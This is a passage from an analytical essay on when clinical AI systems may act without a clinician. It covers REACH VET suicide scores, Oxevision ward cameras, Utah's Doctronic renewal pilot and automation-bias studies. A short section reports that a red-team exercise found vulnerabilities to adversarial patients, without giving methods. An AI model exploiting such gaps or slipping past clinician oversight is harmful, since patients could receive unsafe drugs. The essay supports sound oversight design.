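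Waiting can be the better choice even though real tests make mistakes. With a test that has 90% sensitivity and specificity, waiting for the surgery is worth about 4.4. But a patient who waits six weeks without learning anything and then has the operation anyway gets an average value of 0.6, half that of acting at once.

### Suicide prediction for US veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the best-documented programme that acts on suicide-risk scores. REACH VET, launched in 2017, calculates the scores from 61 variables in health records, such as recent suicide attempts, prescriptions and emergency visits, and each month identifies the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility. A coordinator alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient, often to draw up a safety plan for a crisis.

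An unscripted call is a mild response to elevated risk. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), the VA's head of suicide prevention described one in which the caller tells the veteran about the risk, offers resources and asks for the veteran's views.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recalculated the scores of about 6.3 million patients for five months of 2018. On average the model flagged 6,276 people a month, of whom 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days, a positive predictive value of 0.054%. The model had not flagged 98.1% of the people who died by suicide. For attempts and deaths together, the positive predictive value was 5.2%, and the model missed 85.5% of cases. The programme was already running in 2018, so it may have prevented some of the events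 the model predicted, though the researchers think this effect was small.

Harris and colleagues point out that about 180 patients die by suicide each month and the programme flags about 6,300, so even a perfect model's positive predictive value for deaths over this period could not exceed roughly 2.8%. A monthly list of that size could not justify compulsory admission on the 33% threshold if the aim were only to prevent deaths within the month.

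Positive predictive value also depends heavily on the period measured. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*, a description of the programme in practice, estimates more than 89 suicides over 12 months among about 6,500 flagged veterans, or 1.4%. A hospital that quotes a positive predictive value should state the outcome and the period.

When attempts and deaths are counted together, a response passes the threshold if the harm it does to each person who was not going to attempt suicide is less than about one-eighteenth of the good it does to each person who was. A considerate phone call probably qualifies. Detaining everyone on the list would confine about 5,950 people who would not have attempted suicide that month and about 325 who would have.

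This assumes that the call helps. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) tested this with data on 173,313 people. Patients tend to enter the top tier when they are doing badly and then improve anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the programme's benefit. The study therefore measured how outcomes changed from the six months before a patient was flagged to the six months after. It compared that change with the change for people just below the cut-off, then subtracted the same difference for similar groups from before the programme began.

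The programme was associated with fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, more new safety plans, and a reduction of five percentage points in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt (two points before adjusting for age and sex). Some of the groups had also been following slightly different trends beforehand, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The VA's own staff carried out much of this work.

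The programme had no detectable effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no effect. Their two-year estimate is compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to a quarter more. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, so the programme may save some lives even if no study can show it.

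The evidence supports continuing the calls, mainly because they do little harm and may prevent attempts. A much more intrusive response would need a larger proven benefit, and nobody has shown that using this list provides one.

Targeting different patients might do more good. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped refine the model, told Government Executive that applying a different model to recently hospitalised veterans would reach three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same money and effort. He was describing his own unfinished research, so the figure needs checking, but his reasoning is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a group with a higher underlying risk produces fewer false alarms.

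The cut-off is also a problem because it is a rank within each facility, not a level of risk. A veteran could be flagged at one hospital while someone with the same score elsewhere is not. A ranked list is easier to staff (although coordinators still complained of heavy caseloads), but who gets help then depends on capacity.

The VA has developed a replacement model that adds risk factors such as military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. The change followed journalists' reports that the original gave more weight to being a white man than to factors that mainly affect women. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new version uses 650 predictors, identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. Better prediction would strengthen the case for calling these patients, but the VA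 would still have to test whether the calls prevent deaths.

### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

Oxevision is a camera system that watches a patient's room, alerts staff to unusual activity and can measure pulse and breathing without touching the patient. Half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used it, according to Hits Radio Essex's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, a Press Association report. The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into deaths under mental health services in Essex, has been examining whether to recommend ending its use.

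Keeping patients alive is plainly a legitimate aim, but the evidence on suitability is weaker. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 studies of surveillance on psychiatric wards, nine of them on camera systems of this kind. Half of the 32 were of low quality, and nine declared conflicts of interest, such as funding from a technology company or authors who worked for one. The review found insufficient evidence that surveillance improves safety or reduces costs. This does not prove that the cameras fail, but anyone who wants to put one in a bedroom should bear the burden of proof.

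Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at the supplier, LIO (formerly Oxehealth), told the inquiry that the system had helped staff to respond in 1,774 incidents where patients could otherwise have come to serious harm, and that it frees staff from paperwork. She also accepted that it "may not be suitable for everyone". The 1,774 incidents show that staff use the alerts. Without a comparison with similar wards that have no cameras, it is unclear how many patients would have been harmed without the system, because a nurse on an ordinary round might have found some of them in time.

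An alert is also useless if nobody responds. A lawyer for bereaved families told the Press Association that staff muted alerts and left one patient, Elise Sebastian, alone for nearly 30 minutes before finding her unresponsive. Such failures reduce B in the formula, and a ward with too few nurses to answer the alerts may get almost no benefit from the cameras.

The necessity step depends on what would happen without a camera. In high-secure hospitals, staff usually look through the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*, a 2023 study of one such hospital, explains that these checks can miss a sudden decline, and that repeated checks in person can cause insomnia, which is linked to agitation and suicidal behaviour. For a patient woken several times a night, a camera could be the gentler option.

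Replying to criticism of their study, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) write in *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"* that staff and patients mostly found the system acceptable, although some patients reported paranoia, embarrassment and a loss of dignity. Some disliked being watched by any method. The system had also failed to detect one patient's deterioration before death. A camera is less intrusive only if it replaces some of the checks that disturb patients. Under most of the trusts' policies, staff must continue their usual observations as well, so a patient might be monitored by camera and still have staff checking with a torch at the door.

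Sears (2026) reports in *Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care* that patients and nurses fear video monitoring will erode trust and replace human care. The supplier says some patients find the monitoring reassuring. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, replies that these patients are often reassured because they overestimate what the system can do.

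NHS England sets out eight principles for technology on these wards. Staff should seek consent from every patient who can give it, may use technology to manage safety risks only if it is proportionate to the need, and should never use it to make up for low staffing. They must not apply it as a "blanket approach" to a whole ward. In its *Brief guide*, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health services, similarly expects each person to have their own care plan or risk assessment.

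The formula shows what is wrong with blanket use. Suppose two of the 20 patients on a ward would benefit from a camera. If staff switch on cameras for all 20, p is 10%, so the benefit to each of those two must be more than nine times the harm to each of the others. If staff assess everyone and use cameras for only four patients, including those two, p rises to 50%, and the benefit only has to exceed the harm.

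NSUN objected that the principles are vague and do not oblige trusts to stop anything. This criticism has some merit. NHS England commissioned the review by Griffiths and colleagues and cites its finding that the evidence does not support surveillance as a way to improve safety. Yet a provider may still buy a poorly supported technology if it proceeds with caution, runs a trial and arranges an independent evaluation. The charity Rethink Mental Illness went further in a 2025 update to its *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), calling for a pause until trusts could show that they follow the principles in practice.

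Trusts have made very different decisions about the same device. The table is based on the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). Staff use seclusion rooms to isolate patients who may be dangerous to others, and police bring people to section 136 suites for urgent assessment.

| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | Nearly all mental health wards | Off until the patient agrees, but staff may override this if the patient lacks capacity and it is in their best interests; further exceptions in seclusion |
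| North East London | Seclusion rooms and section 136 suites, after withdrawal from most wards | On by default |
| East London | Seclusion rooms only | Not always sought; a patient cannot opt out without clinicians' agreement |
| South London and Maudsley | No longer used | Not sought while in use |

North East London began using the cameras in a seclusion suite in 2021, where its safety assessment found no high-level risks, and then extended them to bedrooms on 13 more wards in 2023 and 2024. A seclusion room holds someone in an acute crisis whom staff may be unable to approach safely, while an ordinary bedroom may be the only private place a patient has. H is larger in the bedroom and p is probably smaller, so evidence from the seclusion suite could not justify putting cameras in bedrooms.

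The trust's own review in July 2025 recommended ending the use of the cameras in bedrooms. It found insufficient evidence that the system achieved its aims, and little evidence that patients' consent was informed, voluntary and free from coercion. A later paper recommended keeping the cameras in seclusion rooms and section 136 suites, with stronger governance.

In March 2026, the ombudsman ordered the Essex trust to compensate a patient over its use of Oxevision, and the trust then switched to an opt-in policy, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). Stop Oxevision, a campaign led by people with experience of psychiatric care, wants the trust to stop using the system in bedrooms altogether. On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families urged the Lampard Inquiry to recommend suspending the cameras across England,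 according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026). The inquiry's chair has said she would make early recommendations if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026).

On this evidence, routine use in bedrooms fails the test, because it certainly reduces privacy and its benefit is unproven. It is easier to defend temporary use in seclusion, or use in the bedroom of a patient who understands the system and prefers it to being woken.

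### Who sets H and B

Anyone who sets a threshold also chooses a ratio of H to B, even if they never state it. The skin-lesion tool described earlier recommended a biopsy at 20%, which implies a ratio of 1:4. Its designer has in effect decided that finding one cancer is worth no more than four unnecessary biopsies, though many patients would accept far more. A buyer can calculate this ratio for any product by dividing the threshold by one minus the threshold, and can then ask the manufacturer to justify it.

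Manufacturers and hospitals do not bear most of the harm of a false alarm. A hospital faces an inquest if a patient dies, but rarely has to answer for the distress of someone it watched unnecessarily. It is therefore likely to unintentionally set H too low.

Staff and patients also see the benefits of constant observation differently. *Staff and patient experiences of decision-making about continuous observation in psychiatric hospitals* reports interviews with staff and with patients kept under constant watch. A significant invasion of privacy was recognised by 23 of 28 patients and 28 of 31 staff. All 31 staff said that observation could help to prevent harm, but only 20 of the 28 patients did. The sample is small and the observers were people, not cameras, but the results suggest that staff may understand the burden on patients quite well and that the two groups disagree more about whether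 observation helps to prevent harm.

The ratio of H to B also differs between patients. Sophie Alderman, who died by suicide in an Essex hospital in 2022 while under Oxevision monitoring, feared being spied on, and her mother told the inquiry that the monitoring contributed to her paranoia. For a patient like her, H might equal B, which gives a threshold of 50%. Someone who sleeps badly because of night checks might put the ratio at 1:4, which gives a threshold of 20%. If both have a 30% chance of benefiting, the camera is justified only for the second patient, and the hospital could not tell which patient is which by making the software more accurate.

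Asking for consent lets patients apply their own values, provided that refusing is a real option. On a locked ward, a patient may agree because the staff who ask also decide when they can go home. The hospital should offer another way of keeping the patient safe. It should also record how many people refuse, because if nobody ever does, something is probably wrong with how staff ask.

When a patient cannot decide for themselves, or a response also protects other people, someone else has to estimate H and B, preferably using what the patient said when well. NHS England requires providers to involve people who have been psychiatric inpatients in buying, testing and evaluating a technology, and these people could also help to set the ratio.

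They will not agree on a single number, but a range may be enough. If their answers for a particular response run from 1:10 to 1:2, the thresholds run from 9% to 33%. Staff can recommend the response when the score is above 33% and leave it out when the score is below 9%. In between, the score is not enough to decide, and the clinician has to find out what this patient would mind more.

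## Deciding what the system may do without a clinician's approval

After a hospital has graded a decision and chosen a proportionate response, it still has to decide whether a clinician or the software will carry out that response. The software might prepare a prescription for a doctor to send, or it might send the prescription without the doctor's approval.

### Five levels of permission

At the lowest level, the system can only draft a referral letter or propose a dose. It has no connection to the pharmacy or the appointment book, so nothing happens until a clinician places the order. This suits decisions such as withdrawing life support, where much of what matters (the family's account of what the patient wanted, for instance) may never reach the software. Drafting saves the least time, and patients wait if nobody opens the drafts.

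With prior approval, the system prepares the complete action and carries it out once a clinician confirms. Confirming takes seconds, so this is practical for hundreds of decisions a day, and a named person is responsible for each. But a clinician can confirm an order without reading it. The next section covers how often clinicians catch errors.

The system can also announce an action and carry it out after a fixed delay unless someone stops it. For example, it could tell a patient and her doctor on Monday that it will cancel a follow-up scan on Thursday. Routine cases then go through without effort, and the patient gets a chance to object, which a doctor's approval alone does not give her. The hospital has to know that people read the notices, though, because otherwise the system is acting without oversight despite the delay.

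With later review, the system acts at once and a clinician checks every case afterwards. The patient does not wait, and the hospital can estimate the error rate from all its cases. This works for actions that someone can still correct by the time of the review.

When a system acts alone, staff don't check each case, though they may look at a sample. This is reasonable when mistakes are minor and there are too many decisions to review. It is also reasonable when the system must act faster than a person could, as when an insulin pump stops delivery because the wearer's glucose is falling.

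### Why approval matters most before irreversible steps

Suppose the software makes a harmful mistake in 1% of decisions, a clinician reviewing the decisions catches 60% of the mistakes, and each uncaught mistake does 100 units of harm. Checking before the action prevents an average of 0.6 units of harm per decision (0.01 × 0.6 × 100). Checking afterwards prevents only the harm that someone can still repair.

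If 90% of the harm can be repaired, as might be the case when a patient has taken the wrong tablets for two days, later review prevents 0.54 units of harm and prior approval prevents only 0.06 more. Almost none of the harm from an unnecessary operation can be repaired, so prior approval prevents nearly 0.6 units more than later review. If waiting for a clinician harms the average patient by 0.1 units, prior approval is worth the wait for the operation but not for the tablets.

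In general, prior approval beats later review when

e × c × (1 − r) × L > D,

where e is the error rate, c the share of errors a clinician catches, L the harm of an error, r the share of that harm that later review can repair, and D the cost of the delay. The value of r depends on the timing of the review. If the doctor looks at the tablets after four weeks instead of two days, r may be much lower, and the case for prior approval is stronger.

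Permission should therefore attach to an action, not to a product. An emergency department could let its triage software move a patient up the queue alone but require a nurse's approval to move anyone down, because a patient wrongly moved down may deteriorate unseen. (Moving one patient up does push others back, so staff would still have to watch how often it happens.)

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

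Since January 2026, Utah has been testing whether an AI system can progress from needing prior approval to acting almost alone. The system, from the health technology company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions through an online chat. The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), calls the programme the first of its kind in the country.

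Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the state's agreement not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract. That contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

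A patient verifies her identity, photographs an old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. The system also checks Surescripts, a prescription-records network, for a more recent prescription. It then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

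The contract lists 192 permitted drugs, ranging from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the list excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The laboratory exclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the same memo, the Office proposed requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and current laboratory values for apixaban and two other drugs that raise the risk of bleeding. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and banning autonomous renewal of short steroid courses. These sensible rules would grade renewals drug by drug. But the Office drew them up four months after the launch, and the contract had put all 192 drugs through the same stages of review. Utah has since removed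 one drug, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical licensing board.

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor checks |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Before each renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | After the renewal, for every decision |
| Three | Everyone after that | Monthly, for 5–10% of renewals |

Utah officials told the licensing board that the company must show consistent safety in Phase One before Phase Two begins (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The contract names the measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no passing threshold. A hospital writing a similar plan should set the threshold before it has results, because everyone involved will be tempted to call the results good enough once they see them.

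Pharmacists and patients also act as checks on the system. It must label its renewals as AI-generated, and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a Doctronic doctor licensed in Utah. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. In Phases Two and Three, someone can therefore still stop a renewal between the electronic prescription and the patient's first tablet. This safeguard is useful, but a busy pharmacist may have little reason to question a familiar drug at a familiar dose, and the doctor who considers the objection works with the company that issued the renewal.

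### What 250 patients can show

Accounts differ on which renewals doctors must review in the pilot's first phase. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says they review the first 250 "of each drug class". But the contract, which sets the terms, requires review for "the first 250 patients processed through the system", whatever drugs they take.

The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, so 250 renewals per class would have meant 2,250 reviews. Instead, 250 patients are spread over 192 drugs, or about 1.3 patients per drug, although some patients will renew several drugs.

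Suppose doctors find no serious error in any of the 250 patients. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^250. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so 1.2% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same bound. A first phase with no serious errors found would therefore still be compatible with up to 12 serious errors in every 1,000 patients.

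| Patients without a serious error | 95% upper bound | Errors per 100,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (Phase One) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (Phases One and Two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These bounds assume that the doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, the bound after 250 patients rises to about 2%. The bounds are also of little use for judging particular drugs. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots, so if the patients were spread evenly across the drugs, only six or seven would be taking one of these. Even if all of them did well, the error rate for this class could still be more than a third.

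Phase Two would give much better evidence, but patients would be taking the drugs while the state collected it. Phase Three is weak at finding rare errors. If the system processes 1,000 renewals a month and one is seriously wrong, a 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it. Over a year, the reviewers would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the 12 errors, or 46% with a 5% sample. It would be better to review every renewal of the riskier drugs and sample the vitamins lightly.

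### The first five months

The state published early results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

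At those rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, and doctors would accept about 655 of them and query 65. It would escalate the other 280, and doctors would consider about 87 of those escalations unnecessary. The 65 queries matter most for the later phases, because those renewals would then go out without anyone first asking for the missing information.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had queried and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This figure favors the system, because a second review of only the queried cases can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. For a fair comparison, a second doctor would also need to review a sample of the renewals that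 the first approved.

The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each case on the information the system had gathered, and a doctor who reads a tidy interview may not notice a question the system failed to ask. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could test this by having a doctor interview some of the same patients from scratch.

Agreement doesn't establish safety either, since most disagreements are harmless and two doctors can make the same mistake. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Office about three months in. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing at most "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but a doctor was approving every prescription,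 so the record doesn't show how safe the system is without one. The Office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

The status page also covers a red-team exercise, in which outside testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". The Office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent the system from supplying controlled substances. However, the finding about typical users does not cover people who lie to get a drug, and drugs that are not controlled can still be harmful. For example, the permitted drugs include a headache remedy with butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Before removing prior approval, the state should publish which kinds of attack worked and whether the company has fixed the vulnerabilities.

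### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated or poorly suited treatment for months or years.

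State officials refused the next day, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. Their first reason is sound but applies only to Phase One. The board's objection is strongest for the later phases, when a renewal would no longer have to wait for a doctor.

Doctronic and its critics disagree partly about what a renewal involves. In its proposal, Doctronic described routine refills as lower-risk encounters and pointed out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) replied that renewal is not an administrative exercise, because a patient's condition may have changed or a blood test may be overdue. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board, asking it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician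 oversight.

Each description is true of some renewals, but it is hard to tell in advance which one applies. Prescription records show what a patient collected, but not a kidney test showing that the drug had become dangerous or a hospital visit at which someone stopped it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts in its memo that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It still decided not to require access to health records, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and a strict rule might exclude the people who need the service most. Instead, it recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why.

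That compromise is defensible while doctors approve every renewal. In Phase Three, it would be safer to make the system's authority depend on what information it has about the patient. A patient with recent test results on file could get an automatic 90-day renewal, while one without them could get 30 days and an appointment. Nobody would lose access, and an undetected problem would have less time to do harm.

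Removing the doctor also removes the person who would normally answer for a mistake. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a later contract with another company, Nolla Health, banned such disclaimers from the start.

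### Where the pilot stands

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in Phase One seven months after the launch. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots. The contract's 12-month term ended that month, and the company could request one extension of up to 12 months.

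The next phase may also be lighter than planned. Fierce Healthcare describes Phase Two as a check on 10% of cases, but the contract requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients. Checking 10% of those patients would mean reviewing 100 cases, and even if doctors found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate from that phase alone would be about 3%. The contract allows the Office to amend the plan in writing, so anyone judging the pilot should ask which version applies.

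Changing the software could also undermine the evidence. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many escalations overcautious. This may help patients, but the additional approvals would come from cases that the earlier version escalated as too difficult, and the Phase One figures don't measure how well the new version handles them. After such a change, clinicians should again approve at least the affected cases in advance.

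Utah is extending the approach. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a separate pilot with Legion Health excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, and its system must escalate at once if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy. In October the state added three pilots, for initial acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually run without human review. An initial prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no clinician has already chosen the drug for this patient and nobody knows how the patient will react to it. Good results with renewals would therefore not justify the same permission for new prescriptions.

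### Limiting who uses the system

The staged authorisation proposed by the UK's National Commission would at first limit a product to selected healthcare providers, whereas Utah limits what the software may do at each stage but lets any eligible resident with an internet connection use it.

A renewal system can start with selected clinics that already treat the patients. These clinics hold the patients' test results and may hear when one of them goes into hospital, so they can find harms that an online service would miss. The drawback is that they may have better records and more staff than the places that adopt the system later.

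The two approaches work well together. A product could begin with prior approval in a few clinics, move to later review there, and return to prior approval when it reaches a new kind of clinic. This is slower. The British scheme is still a proposal, so it has no results to compare with Utah's.

### Emergencies

Prior approval can itself cause permanent harm if the patient deteriorates while the system waits for an answer. Suppose software that starts an urgent treatment is wrong for 5% of patients, a clinician would catch 60% of those errors, and each error does 20 units of irreversible harm. Approval then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 units of harm per patient. If each minute of waiting does 0.1 units of harm to each of the 95% who need the treatment, a ten-minute wait does an average of 0.95 units of harm per patient, more than approval prevents. Approval does more harm than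 good once the wait exceeds a little over six minutes.

A hospital can set that number as a deadline in the software, which sends a clinician an approval request immediately and starts the treatment if nobody has answered in time. The hospital should compare the deadline with how quickly staff respond at three in the morning, since they may respond much faster during the day.

Where even a short wait is too long, clinicians should approve a rule in advance instead of each individual action. This preserves human judgement because people set the rule when they have time to think. An automated external defibrillator works this way. Specialists have already decided which heart rhythms justify a shock, and the device checks whether the patient has one of them. UNESCO's principle that humans should make the final determination in life-and-death decisions is hard to apply literally here, because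 withholding a shock is also irreversible.

The rule should name the exact conditions and allow only the smallest action that prevents the permanent harm. The system should alert a named clinician as it acts, and that clinician should be able to stop it. Someone should review every use within hours, because a monthly sample is far too slow for such an exception. The system's emergency authority should end when a clinician takes over. A later section covers withdrawing authority as a patient's condition changes.

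Utah already has a rule like this for pharmacists. The Office's memo cites a regulation that lets them dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The drug must not be a controlled substance, the patient must currently be using it, and the prescription must be on file at the pharmacy. A renewal system could work the same way. If a patient runs out of a blood thinner on a Saturday, no doctor is available, and she reports no bleeding, the system could authorise a few days' supply and book a review for Monday. A full 90-day renewal would be far more than the emergency requires.

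Hospitals also need to keep this exception narrow. If a ward has too few doctors, every request can look like an emergency, and the software will gradually take over decisions that nobody meant to give it. Managers should count how often the system acts because a deadline expired, and treat a rising number as a staffing problem. Withdrawing life support should never fall under the exception, because continuing treatment while the doctors confer keeps the choice open.

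## Enabling clinicians to disagree with the system

The comparison of prior approval with later review assumed that clinicians catch 60% of the system's mistakes, but that share depends on how the hospital arranges the work. If clinicians catch only 10%, patients wait just as long for approval but get a sixth of the protection.

### What an override needs

In a 2026 commentary, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions under which a clinician's judgement can protect patients. The clinician must know the system and have time to check its output, the authority to reject its advice, and a practical way to step in. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a summary from one of the institutions involved, hospitals should build these conditions into the clinical environment rather than depend on individual vigilance.

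If one of the four conditions is missing, the other three may not be enough. Suppose a triage nurse notices that a patient's score is based on another patient's blood pressure. She has the knowledge, time and seniority to object, but only an administrator can change the queue, and the administrator does not start work until nine. The patient still has to wait, even though the department formally has human oversight.

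A clinician's signature doesn't prove that the conditions were met. The scoping review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* cautions that a required signature documents a checkpoint but doesn't show that the signer had real authority to decide.

Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, propose a more exact test, which compares what a specific checking task requires with what the person assigned to it can do. A doctor who has an hour to approve 40 AI-written discharge summaries can spend 90 seconds on each. If checking a summary against the notes takes four minutes, she can check 15, and the other 25 go out under her name unchecked. The researchers developed the test from 64 Reddit discussions, so they can't say how common the problem is. Some of those discussions suggest it might arise when managers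 fill the time saved on drafting with extra work, even though the checking still has to be done.

### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

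| Radiologist's experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Clinics would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the effect may be smaller in practice. It could also be larger, because radiologists who have seen a system succeed a thousand times have more reason to trust it than those who have seen it succeed ten times.

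Showing clinicians how a system reached its output may not be enough to help them reject its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 US clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When they also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, the drop was 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, cites this result alongside another study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

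Training does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

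The physicians with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. That 14.4-point gap is an average over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained planted errors in only three of them. If those errors caused the whole gap, they lowered accuracy in the three affected cases by about 29 points. The trial was small, but the physicians had been trained to look for such mistakes and were free to ignore the model.

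*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to showing what persuades doctors. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each received 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from a system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

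On 48 occasions, a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer on 23 of the 25 occasions when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's, but on only 8 of the 23 when at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, designers can't assume that adding references will help doctors spot errors, because a reference that seems relevant can also lead them to abandon a correct answer.

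### Designing the override

The screen should show clinicians what the system relied on in each case. For a triage score, that means each input with its time and source, along with anything missing. A nurse can then see that a blood pressure reading is six hours old, which she could not learn from a general description of the algorithm. The screen should also flag patients from groups on which nobody has tested the system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A link to the exact line in the record is therefore more useful than a link to the whole record.

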